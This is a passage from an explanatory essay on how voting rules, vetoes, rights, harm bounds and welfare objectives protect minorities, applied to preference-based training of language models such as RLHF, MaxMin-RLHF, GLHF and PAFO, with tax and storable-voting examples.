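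Bargaining is mostly missing from AI training too. Annotators usually judge answers separately and can't offer to support another group's preferred answer to one question in return for support on the next. Without such deals, an outvoted group of annotators has no way to break up the majority.

### Tax supermajorities in American states

Sixteen American states require a supermajority of legislators for at least some tax rises. The effect of these rules is hard to measure because states don't adopt them at random. In *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, Knight (2000) argued that states inclined towards high taxes are more likely to adopt the rules, so simply comparing states with and without them understates their effect. He controlled for lasting differences between states and used the difficulty of amending each state's constitution to separate the effect of the rules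 from the attitudes that led states to adopt them. He concluded that the rules had significantly reduced taxes.

Supermajority requirements for tax increases may lower taxes only temporarily. Lee (2014), in *The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California*, compared California with a combination of other states chosen to resemble it. From 1979 to 2008, the state's two-thirds rule cut taxes other than property tax by an average of $1.44 per $100 of personal income, or 21% of the total tax burden. The effect was immediate but weakened over time. The 1978 ballot measure that introduced the rule also capped property taxes, so the estimate may not fully isolate the effect of the voting requirement. Lee then studied 47 states from 1960 to 2008 and reported in a 2019 summary that the tax burden returned to its original level after about 12 years.

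The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes these rules, notes in *State Supermajority Rules to Raise Revenues* that states with strict requirements have nearly the same average taxes as other states. Knight's point about which states adopt the rules weakens this comparison. The think tank also argues that legislators raise fees instead of taxes, and that this hurts people on low incomes. But Lee (2021), in *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?*, found that fee increases didn't explain why the rules' effect faded.

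These studies measure how much states collect, so they don't directly show what happened to the poorest. The design of the rules gives some indication, because they apply to tax rises but usually not to cuts. In the example with a starting tax of 50%, a simple majority could therefore still cut the tax to one third, whereas a two-thirds rule for all changes would have protected the poorest from that cut. The think tank points out that repealing a tax break often counts as a tax rise too. Legislators can then create a break with a simple majority but need a supermajority to remove it, which helps those who already have one.

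### The starting model as a default

In RLHF, the default is the starting model, and the KL penalty can protect it rather like a supermajority rule. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 10% of the time and B the rest. From the formulas for rewards and for the trained model's answers, we can calculate how many people must prefer A before the trained model gives it half of the time:

| λ | Majority needed for A |
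|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.32 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 55% |

A λ of about 0.32 is therefore equivalent to a two-thirds rule in this case. Developers could also impose such a rule directly, for example by training only on comparisons where at least two thirds of annotators agreed and leaving the model's behaviour unchanged elsewhere.

Either method would protect the people whom the starting model already serves well. If that model tends to comfort bereaved users in secular terms, a penalty or a two-thirds rule would protect secular users from a religious majority but wouldn't help a religious minority. Developers set this default when they select the training text and the first examples of good behaviour. They don't usually choose the penalty's weight, λ, with minorities in mind, so any protection it gives them is accidental.

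### A share of the vetoes

A supermajority rule lets a group above a certain size block any proposal, while a slightly smaller group can block none. In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that veto power should instead grow gradually with a group's size, so that a group with a given share of the voters could veto about the same share of the options.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) gives the exact rule for how many options a group can veto. The number of vetoes is the number of options times the group's share of the voters, rounded up to a whole number, minus one. With ten options, a group of exactly 30% gets two vetoes, and a group of just over 30% gets three. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

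Suppose a town of 100 people is choosing among ten school curriculums, numbered from 1 to 10. Seventy residents prefer lower numbers, and the other 30 prefer higher numbers. Majority rule picks 1, which is the worst option for the 30. If the 30 have two vetoes, they can rule out 1 and 2, while the 70 have six vetoes and can rule out 5 to 10. That leaves 3 and 4. The majority likes both much better than the minority does, but neither is among the minority's two worst options. If one person moved from the larger group to the smaller, the smaller group would gain a third veto and only 4 would remain.

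Moulin proved that at least one option always survives proportional vetoes, so this rule doesn't need a status quo to fall back on. Vetoes can't be made much stronger without losing this guarantee. In Moulin's version, the members of a group must agree on a set of options they all prefer to the one they are blocking. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers what happens if each member may prefer different options to the blocked one. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each can veto their last choice, which removes C and A. Together they can also veto B, because the first voter prefers A and the second prefers C, so no option is left.

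Proportional vetoes can also make the average result worse for people. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of rules that let designers give up some minority protection in return for a tighter limit on how bad the average result can be. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) explores a similar compromise and lists earlier uses of proportional vetoes in choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

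The weak point is that whoever draws up the list of options can make the vetoes nearly worthless. If someone added ten near-copies of curriculum 1, the 30 would have five vetoes instead of two, but would need 12 to get rid of everything they had blocked before.

### Vetoes on AI-written answers

Because a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of answers, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) measures a group's veto power by how likely a chosen model is to produce each statement, rather than by counting statements. A group of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements that the model produces more than 70% of the time.

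Chooi and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. Under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, the insult could win if a slight majority preferred it. The proportional veto would let any group of more than 1% block it. But if the model produced insults 40% of the time, a 30% minority couldn't block them all. The model's usual output therefore acts as the default, so whoever chooses the model and its instructions decides how much protection a minority gets. They suggest using a model that has not yet been tuned on human preferences, or asking a model to write from the perspective of randomly chosen voters.

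One method for finding an acceptable statement starts with a batch of generated statements. It repeatedly picks a person at random and removes the remaining statement that person likes least, until one statement is left. The number of statements and people needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

The method was tested on six political topics with simulated voters, each played by a language model given a description of a person. Each winning statement was scored by the share of voters one would have to ignore in every group before no group could block it. On abortion, this share averaged 0.1% for a veto method, a slightly worse 1.1% for the Schulze method, and 8.7% for picking the statement with the most first-choice votes.

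The gap was larger when a language model wrote a compromise without knowing who it was for. When all the voters were conservatives, the average for its statements on abortion was 28%, compared with 0.1% for the veto method. Describing a sample of the voters to the model reduced the average to 11%. The differences were smaller on most other topics. No real people voted, so these figures are only a first indication of what vetoes would do for an actual minority.

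*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag any they found unacceptable. The researchers first accepted every answer that at least half of these annotators approved of. In 50 cases, this let through an answer that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto. They then tried a version of the veto that people could use only against answers they disapproved of. In 52 cases, this let through an answer that fewer than half approved of.

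Their preferred rule combines the two protections. It compares the number of people who want to block an answer with the number who approve of it, not with the whole population. If everyone else approves, a group of 10% can block about 11% of the options and a group of 30% can block about 43%. A group of nearly half can block almost all of them, so no answer gets through without majority approval. In the 319 cases, every answer this rule let through passed both tests.

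A filter like this can reject every answer, so developers would still need to choose a fallback, such as declining to answer or giving the least unpopular reply. Declining is a poor default for people who need the information, like a patient asking about a controversial treatment. The researchers applied their rules to existing judgments and did not train a model on the results.

### Rights that no vote can override

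Developers can also exempt some behaviour from voting. In the tax example, suppose everyone has a right to a payment of at least 35. The median voter still wants as little tax as possible above one third, so chooses 44%, the lowest rate that funds the guarantee. The poorest receive 35 instead of 28, whatever the tax was before the vote, and they don't need to persuade anyone or be numerous enough to block a proposal.

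But a right can also protect the rich. If nobody could be taxed more than 20% of their earnings, the payment would be only 18. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, try to separate rights that democracies need from privileges that powerful groups have secured. They would protect individual liberties, such as free speech and equality before the law, and the democratic process, so that a majority can't abolish fair elections. They would leave ordinary laws to majorities. On this view, neither a guaranteed payment nor a cap on taxes would automatically be protected, and the poorest would still depend on votes for most of their income.

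No right is entirely beyond politics. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* points out that Americans can remove a constitutional right by amending the constitution, so the right is protected by a strict supermajority rule. An AI developer, by contrast, may be able to change a fixed rule without any vote, unless a law or contract prevents it.

For a chatbot, a right would be a rule that holds however many people dislike the result. Such a rule could require the chatbot that advises university applicants to mention Pell Grants whenever someone asks how to pay for college, which would protect poorer students even if most users found the information a nuisance. But a rule like this covers only problems that someone thought of in advance, whereas a veto lets a group object to harms that nobody foresaw.

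Developers already train some models on written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Halpern and colleagues note that such a list comes from combining people's views, and that someone must still use their judgment when the principles conflict. If a majority of annotators decide what goes on the list, a minority could be outvoted at that stage instead. Whoever writes the rules also chooses the default, which is what the system does when the most popular answer is forbidden.

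### Limiting how much anyone can lose

Harm bounds limit how badly a system may treat any person or group, without fixing in advance what it must do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train for the highest average welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. It measures welfare relative to a model that picks between two answers by tossing a coin. A floor of zero means that nobody may be worse off than under that model. This floor can always be met, because the coin-tossing model meets it. Raising the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach at once gives the max-min objective.

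They prove that the best model under these limits also maximises a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the earlier example, where 90% of people gain only from answer A and the other 10% only from B, a model has to give each answer half the time to meet a floor of zero. The corresponding weighted average raises the minority's total weight from 0.1 to 0.9, equal to the majority's.

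A harm bound, which keeps each group from being worse off than under a default, reduces average welfare less when a model answers many questions, because people can gain on some and lose on others. But it can also let the model side against the minority in every dispute. Suppose the default is a coin toss, the two groups disagree on five questions out of ten, and every question matters equally. If the model always sides with the majority, the minority gets its preferred answer only on the five questions where everyone agrees. It would expect the same number from coin tosses, so the model meets the bound. If the groups disagreed on seven questions, the model would have to side with the minority on two of them. Developers could set a separate floor for the disputed questions, but they would first have to identify them.

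Wojtowicz and colleagues tried their method on the choices of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. They calculated how each annotator would fare under different training objectives, without training a new chatbot. Some annotators did worse than the coin under ordinary RLHF, and some did when the objective was average welfare. With harm bounds, nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of people who were hard to protect.

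The calculation reduced each answer to 15 features and assumed that people's preferences added up across them, so it would not count any harm that the features missed. It also required separate estimates of what each person wanted, and an annotator who exaggerated a loss might gain extra weight.

A coin toss is a convenient baseline but not obviously a fair one. If one of the two answers is dangerous, a guarantee of doing no worse than a coin toss gives a group very little protection. Developers could use the starting model as the baseline instead, but any group that model already served badly would then have a low floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that whoever sets the floors gains power, and they leave open who that should be. They add that developers already exercise similar power when they choose annotators for RLHF.

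## Training objectives that count groups separately

A harm bound sets a minimum outcome for each group but doesn't specify how a system should choose among outcomes above that minimum. Developers can also include the groups in the training objective, which usually requires recording who made each comparison.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what is lost when everyone's choices are pooled. Half of a population values answer A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, while the other half values C at 1, B at 0.5 and A at 0. Every pooled comparison splits 50–50, so a single reward model can't rank the answers. It may favor A or C by chance, and either is worthless to half the people. If developers know which half made each choice, they can learn separate rewards for each half and find that B is worth 0.5 to everyone.

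All three answers have an average utility of 0.5, so developers who maximise the average have no reason to pick B over A or C. They would have a reason only if their goal also depended on how utility is spread among the groups.

### Raising the lowest score

A max-min objective maximises the welfare of the worst-off group. Here it selects B, because the lowest score is 0.5 under B and zero under A and C. The philosopher John Rawls defended the idea by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. He thought they would want the worst position in society to be as good as possible, whereas Rae had assumed that people in a similar position would want to get their way as often as possible. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) cites Robert Nozick's objection that this approach is too risk-averse.

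Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the idea to RLHF. They first proved that a group loses at least a certain amount when developers train a model on a single set of rewards instead of the group's own. This minimum loss is proportional to:

d × (1 − s)/λ²

Here, s is the group's share of the feedback, and d measures how much more distinctive its choices are than other groups'. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10%, the minimum loss rises by 80%. Halving λ quadruples the minimum loss, which fits the earlier finding that a weak KL penalty magnifies a majority's lead. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It applies only to training on one set of rewards, so a single chatbot might still suit several groups if developers trained it on several sets.

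One method uses a separate reward model for each group. If developers don't know who belongs to which group, they assign each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices. They retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. When they train the chatbot, they check at every step which group's average reward is lowest, and adjust the chatbot to raise it.

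Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test was easy because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about tone, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups.

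They then used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, and had GPT-4 play pairs of groups with different preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the figure fell to 42%. If the model had merely lacked data about the group, it should have been right about half the time, so a score below 50% suggests that it was applying the majority's preferences to the smaller group.

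The chatbots showed a similar pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each one with the original Tulu2-7B by each group's standards. Averaged over three pairs of groups, ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one majority won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min version won about 57% by both. However, its reward models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with ordinary RLHF trained on equal groups, which won 55% and 53%. The remaining advantage is small for a test with only 50 prompts, so balanced data may have helped the minority more than the max-min objective did.

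Max-min training is meant to make the worst-served group's score as high as possible, but it can fail to do so. *APPA* (2026) compared it with a method that keeps adjusting each group's weight. On survey questions about which groups disagree, max-min training often made the groups' scores more equal but left the worst-served group with a lower score than the adjustable weights did.

### When a tiny group decides

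In the earlier tax example, the median voter chose a rate of 33%. A max-min objective sets the rate that the worst-off person, someone with no income, would choose, which is 71%. The payment rises from 28 to 43, but the median voter is worse off than with no tax. The objective would set the rate at 71% even if only one person in the town had no income.

This is the main objection to max-min: a tiny group can dictate the result, however little it gains and however much everyone else loses. A less extreme goal is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together instead of looking only at the lowest. (It is named after the same mathematician as Nash learning but is a different idea.) Suppose 90 people and 10 people value three answers as follows. The product column shows the hundredth root of all 100 utilities multiplied together, which keeps the numbers readable:

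| Answer | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | **0.91** | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | **0.85** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |

Maximising the average picks A, which gives the minority almost nothing. Max-min picks C, which, compared with B, takes 0.35 from each of the 90 people in the majority to give each of the 10 in the minority an extra 0.05. Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's utilities together, picks B. A product falls sharply when any of its factors gets close to zero, so the minority's gain from 0.1 to 0.5 outweighs the majority's small loss. The further gain to 0.55 is far too small to offset the majority's loss under C.

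Nash welfare protects a small group less than a large one if it multiplies one score per person. With one person in the minority instead of ten, A would score higher. Developers could instead multiply one score per group, and B would then score higher whatever the groups' sizes. But this gives each member of a small group much more influence than each member of a large one.

These goals belong to one family, which *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used to choose statements for groups. A setting called α controls how much priority the worse-off get. Setting α to 0 gives the average, setting it to 1 gives Nash welfare, and the goal approaches max-min as α grows without limit. In the example, any α between about 0.6 and 25 picks B, so developers wouldn't need to choose it precisely, but they can't count on this in general. *AI Alignment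 through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, warns that such methods depend strongly on the choice of welfare function.

A tiny group can still have power under Nash welfare. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a single person with a utility of zero makes both the product and the minimum zero, whatever everyone else gets. If A had been worth exactly nothing to one person in a million, any answer worth something to everybody would have had higher Nash welfare.

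The starting point of each group's reward scale therefore matters a great deal, but it can't be determined from comparisons between answers. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of a group's rewards wouldn't change its predictions. A max-min objective could then favour a group just because its reward model produced lower numbers. Developers can avoid this by measuring each group's gain over a common default, such as the starting model, but a group that the default already serves well may then look neglected because its gain is small.

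Max-min also ignores every score above the minimum. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of three people who score 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Cutting the second score to 0.8 hurts one person and helps nobody, but the minimum is still 0.1. A stricter version called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores.

### Answers in proportion to numbers

Developers can give each group influence in proportion to its size instead of giving priority to whoever is worst off. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and Nash learning always give the more popular of two answers, so they switch completely if opinion shifts from 50.1% for A to 50.1% for B. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that these methods ignore nearly half the population and change drastically with tiny shifts in opinion. They want the chance of getting each group's favourite answer to be at least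 roughly proportional to the group's size.

The purest way to do this is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and adopts that person's favourite, much like the lottery in Koster and colleagues' bonus rounds. Nobody can gain by lying, because your ballot matters only if you are picked, and then you want it to show your real favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers may not need to hold a draw, because a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery if each person's utility for an answer is the sum of their utilities for its features.

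Random dictatorship ignores second choices. In Zhong and colleagues' example, it would select A half of the time and C the other half, but never the compromise, B, because it is nobody's favourite. Everyone's expected utility would still be 0.5, but half of the people would get nothing each time.

It also requires developers to know how many people like each answer best, and pooled comparisons don't fully reveal this. Kim and colleagues describe two populations. In the first, a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. In the second, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third rank them C, B, A. In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two thirds to one third. But a third of the first population likes B best, while nobody in the second does.

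The comparisons do put a ceiling on each group's size. People whose favourite is A choose it over any rival, so their share of the population can't exceed A's lowest vote share in any comparison. In this example, the ceiling is two thirds for A and one third each for B and C. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to its ceiling, so the system gives A half of the time and B and C a quarter each. In both populations, every group's favourite gets at least three quarters of its proportional share. But in the second, a quarter of the answers are nobody's favourite.

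With only two answers, the ceilings add up to 100% and the method is exactly proportional. The guarantee can become much weaker as the number of answers grows. Suppose every comparison among M answers splits 50–50. Developers can't tell the answers apart from these comparisons, so the safest choice is to give each one equally often. But half of the people might rank one answer, A, first and the other half might rank it last. A would then be the favourite of half the population but get only 1/M of the probability, which is 2/M of its proportional share. No method that relies on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than this in every case, so with 20 answers the most it could guarantee is a tenth of an answer's proportional share.

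Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred RLHF's choice to a randomly picked film 78% of the time and Nash learning's choice 77% of the time, but both methods left out some people's favourites. People preferred the proportional method's choice only 60% of the time, but it picked even the most neglected film about half as often as that film's number of fans would justify.

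They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the original model. A version trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model, won 86%. The most neglected colour got 9% of its proportional share under the proportional method and almost none under DPO. The gap in win rates was much smaller when 80% of the simulated people wanted one tone of voice and 20% wanted another. The proportional version then won 84% of comparisons, against 85% for DPO, and the more neglected group got 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under DPO.

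No method can always pick a Condorcet winner and also give every group a share. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that lets developers move gradually from proportional answers towards the majority's choice. Their method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. For example, a group with a third of the population can never get its favourite more than two thirds of the time.

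### When a lottery is fair

A proportional lottery works well for shared choices that come up often and matter little each time, such as the music in an office. If 60 people like jazz and 40 like folk, both groups regularly hear what they like, and an afternoon of the other group's music does little harm.

A proportional lottery works less well when people ask separately. Suppose 60% of bereaved users want religious consolation and 40% want secular consolation. A chatbot that always gave religious consolation would satisfy 60% of users. One that chose at random, giving religious consolation 60% of the time and secular consolation 40% of the time, would satisfy only 52%, because it would often give users the kind they didn't want. The minority would get what it wanted 40% of the time instead of never, but the majority would get what it wanted 60% of the time instead of always.

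Giving answers in proportion to how many annotators hold them makes no sense when one of the answers is dangerous. If 5% of annotators believed something false about the dose of a drug, a chatbot that did this would repeat it to one patient in twenty.

A lottery is also little use for setting a single tax rate. Suppose the town in the earlier example draws lots each year, with equal odds, between no tax, which the rich prefer, and the 71% rate that someone with no income would choose. The poorest then get either nothing or 43, an average of about 22. Under majority rule they would get 28 every year. A fixed tax halfway between the two rates would give them about 30, more than the lottery's average, because each further rise in the tax adds less revenue than the one before. In this example, the poor are worse off with an equal chance of deciding than when the median voter decides, and they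 can't plan from one year to the next.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can often avoid the problem by giving different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues, whose coffee-ratings test showed the weakness of Nash learning's average guarantee, designed a method for this called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It is meant to guarantee good results for every group that the developers name in advance.

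Counting groups separately is difficult because people belong to several at once. Someone may be under 30, a parent and an expert on coffee, and each group may prefer something different. Treating every combination as a separate group would leave most with almost no data, because 20 overlapping groups can form more than a million combinations.

GLHF instead keeps one mix of answers for each named group, and gives each user a blend of the mixes for their groups. When a user compares two answers, GLHF updates the mixes for all of that user's groups. It also gives a group's mix more weight in the blend if the group would have preferred that mix to the answers its members have been getting.

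With enough comparisons, no fixed mix of answers can do better than the method's answers, on average, in comparisons within any named group. Each group's distortion then has the same limit that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1. Each user needs to supply only one comparison. But halving a group's error takes about four times as many comparisons from its members, so small groups wait longest for good answers.

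GLHF's goal is more demanding than max-min in one respect. If nothing the chatbot can offer pleases one group much, a max-min objective gives developers no reason to improve other groups' answers once those groups are above that low level. GLHF instead compares each group with the best fixed mix that the group itself could have had.

GLHF reduced the worst-served group's distortion in the coffee test from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08. Serving the four coffees at random, with no training, scored 1.12. Nash learning had raised the population's average welfare but left several groups worse off than random serving would have. Random answers are not a safe alternative, though. Brodkey and colleagues also had a language model play different people rating six explanations of why the sky is blue. Random answers scored 1.74, partly because two of the explanations were wrong, while Nash learning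 scored 1.36 and GLHF 1.07.

These tests may slightly overstate how much GLHF helps. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and included some groups because their tastes were unusual. GLHF would help less if membership in the named groups did little to predict what people wanted.

### Helping a minority without hurting the majority

GLHF needs information about a user's groups whenever it answers. A chatbot could instead infer what people want from their earlier choices, but models that do this can still serve people with unusual preferences poorly. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) measured how often such reward models correctly predicted people's choices on two benchmarks. In one, the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In the other, it was three small groups, each with 5% of users.

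They began with a personalised reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. They then tried training it further on the minority's comparisons alone:

| Training | First benchmark: minority | First benchmark: majority | Second benchmark: minority | Second benchmark: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's comparisons | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Further training on the minority alone | 87% | 74% | 83% | 49% |
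| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

Training on the minority alone helped the minority a lot, but made the model no better than chance for the majority on the second benchmark. Developers could keep both versions and use whichever suited each user, but they would have to know which group the user was in.

PAFO combines the versions by distillation, which transfers what several models have learned into one. For each pair of answers in the training data, the reward model for the user's group estimates how likely that user is to prefer one answer to the other. Zhao and colleagues train a single model to match both these estimates and the user's actual choice. This model takes as input who the user is and some of their earlier choices, but not their group, so developers need group labels only during training.

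Distillation did not lower accuracy for the majority on either benchmark. The minority kept only about a third of what it had gained from further training on its own comparisons, so the main benefit of distillation was removing the harm to the majority. Giving the minority's comparisons more weight did nearly as well for the minority, with an accuracy of about 73% on both benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy for the majority by two percentage points on the second. All these figures measure how well the models predict choices, so they don't show how much users would have liked the resulting chatbots.

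### Who decides what counts as a group

Developers who use these methods have to decide which differences between people matter. Zhong and colleagues take the groups, their weights and the acceptable preferences as given. Brodkey and colleagues also need a list of groups before training starts. MaxMin-RLHF can sort people by their choices, and in tests it sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds. But those users came from two groups with clearly different tastes, and the researchers had set the number of groups to two. Kim and colleagues avoid group labels by grouping people according to their favourite answer, so whoever lists the answers also determines the groups.

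Sorting people by their choices can't distinguish a vulnerable minority from a small group that enjoys insulting that minority, because both make unusual choices. The second group may also be the hardest to satisfy with acceptable answers, in which case a max-min objective would give it the most influence. Someone has to rule out that group's preferences before training, and they could use the same power to exclude an unpopular minority.

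*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes how max-min methods that compare group averages can miss the people who most need protection when the groups are broad. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while in another group 95% of people score 0.9 and 5% score 0.1. The second group's average is 0.86, so the method concentrates on the first group, even though the worst-off people are in the second.

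Overlapping groups can also hide people who don't get the answer they want. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, a population has three equally large types of people, all of whom want answer A. One named group contains the first and second types, and another contains the second and third. If only the second type gets A, half of each group is satisfied, but only a third of the population is. Adding the whole population to the list of groups would reveal the problem. Naming many small groups would also help, but developers would then have fewer comparisons from each.

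Even with the right groups, giving people different answers can't settle a decision that binds everyone, such as a tax. A chatbot's answers can also affect people other than the user. If a landlord asks for help choosing tenants, a personalised chatbot might learn to give the advice that landlords like best, but rejected applicants would have had no say in it.

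## Votes that carry intensity or accumulate over time

When one decision binds everyone, the people who wanted a different one lose. But a minority needn't lose every time, and if it can win only some decisions, it will want to win the ones it cares about most. Economists have designed voting systems that let people put more weight on some decisions than on others, while giving everyone the same total to divide among them.

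### Saving votes for what matters

Suppose a town of 100 people has three decisions to make, and 60 residents always disagree with the other 40. Under storable votes, a system the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, each resident gets three votes to use whenever they like. The 60 cast one vote each on every decision. The 40 sit out the first two, then cast all their votes on the third and win it 120 to 60.

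If the third decision is worth 1 to each of the 60 and 3 to each of the 40, the majority loses 60 in total and the minority gains 120. Had the majority cared more, it could have saved its votes too and won by 180 votes to 120. The minority therefore tends to win when it cares a lot and the majority cares little, as Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) point out in *Minorities and Storable Votes*.

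An experiment tested this with students in committees split three against two. Each committee voted on two proposals, and each member had one regular vote per proposal plus two bonus votes. A computer decided how many points each person would earn from winning. The minority won about 15% of the time when members of the same group had different amounts at stake, and 20–25% of the time when they had the same amount at stake. It would never have won under ordinary majority rule.

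Casella, Palfrey and Riezman measured how much each voting rule improved total welfare over a coin toss, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Compared with majority rule, storable votes lowered this share by almost 10 percentage points when stakes varied within groups and raised it by 2 points when they didn't. Players often chose the wrong number of votes, but they cast more when they had more at stake. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey also found in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* that this was enough to bring total welfare close to what perfect play would have achieved.

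A minority is less likely to win if the majority can guess where it will concentrate its votes. In the town, the 60 could have put 121 votes on the third decision and kept 59 for the others. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, compare this to hide-and-seek, in which the minority has to concentrate its votes unpredictably. In their experiment, students had four votes each for four decisions. A minority of two against three won about a third of the decisions, and a minority half the size of the majority won about a quarter. Letting each side discuss tactics made little difference. Every decision was worth the same to every student, so each minority victory lowered the students' combined payoff, and the case for these victories rests on fairness alone.

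Very small groups win nothing if the majority spreads its votes evenly, unless there are many decisions. With three decisions, a group of 24 has 72 votes, so it loses even if it puts them all on one decision, because the other 76 people cast one vote each. With ten decisions, a group of 10 could put all 100 of its votes on one decision and win by 100 to 90.

*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of giving each voter one bonus vote in student elections at Columbia University. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it would have won at least one contest 15–30% of the time. When it won, total welfare would have risen in 85–95% of cases.

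### Making each extra vote cost more

In quadratic voting, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl analysed, casting n votes on a decision takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. This discourages people from spending all their credits on one decision.

Suppose someone would gain v from winning, and thinks each extra vote has a probability q of changing the result. An extra vote is then worth q × v to them. Once they have n votes, another costs about 2n credits. If a credit is worth 1 to them, they stop buying when the two are equal:

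n = q × v/2

Someone who cares five times as much buys five times as many votes, at 25 times the cost. In the vote on the evening bus, each of the 30 riders had five times as much at stake as each of the other 70 residents, so under quadratic voting the bus would survive by 150 votes to 70. If every vote cost the same, people would buy either none or as many as they could afford. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review, Lalley and Weyl proved that the quadratic price is the only one that leads to efficient decisions for any distribution of preferences, if voters treat the price of influence as fixed.

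If people paid for votes with money, the rich would have more influence. If two residents felt equally strongly but a pound mattered a tenth as much to one of them, that resident would buy ten times as many votes. A person with no money could buy none, however much they stood to lose.

Designers can avoid this by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several decisions. Suppose each resident in the town of 60 and 40 gets 14 credits. The three decisions are worth 3, 2 and 1 to each member of the majority, and 1, 2 and 3 to each member of the minority. Each resident can cast votes that match these values, because 3, 2 and 1 votes use 9, 4 and 1 credits, for a total of 14. The majority wins the first decision by 180 to 40 and the second by 120 to 80, and the minority wins the third by 120 to 60.

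With equal budgets, people can show which decisions matter most to them, but not how much they need to win compared with other people. If the decisions were worth 10, 20 and 30 to each member of the minority, each would still cast 1, 2 and 3 votes. Someone who could lose their home has no more total influence than someone who is mildly interested in everything. The poorest could win the decision that matters most to them, but their greater need wouldn't help them win any others.

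Quadratic voting also protects a small group that cares equally about every decision less than storable votes do, because each extra vote on the same decision takes more credits than the last. If each person has three credits for three decisions, putting all three on one decision gives only 1.73 votes. A group of 30 that did this would lose by 52 to 70 against a majority of 70 that spread its credits evenly. With storable votes, the group would win by 90 to 70.

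### A test on Californian proposals

*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) tested both systems on 647 Californians, using four proposals drafted for the state's 2016 ballot, including one on bilingual teaching and one on reporting undocumented immigrants. Each person divided 100 points among the proposals according to how important each one was to them. Half of the participants then received one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2.

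Both systems produced the same four results as majority voting. To find out how often the results might differ, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 imaginary electorates from each group's answers. Under several assumptions about how people would vote, the minority won at least one proposal in an average of 35% of electorates with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting. Total welfare was higher on average than under majority voting.

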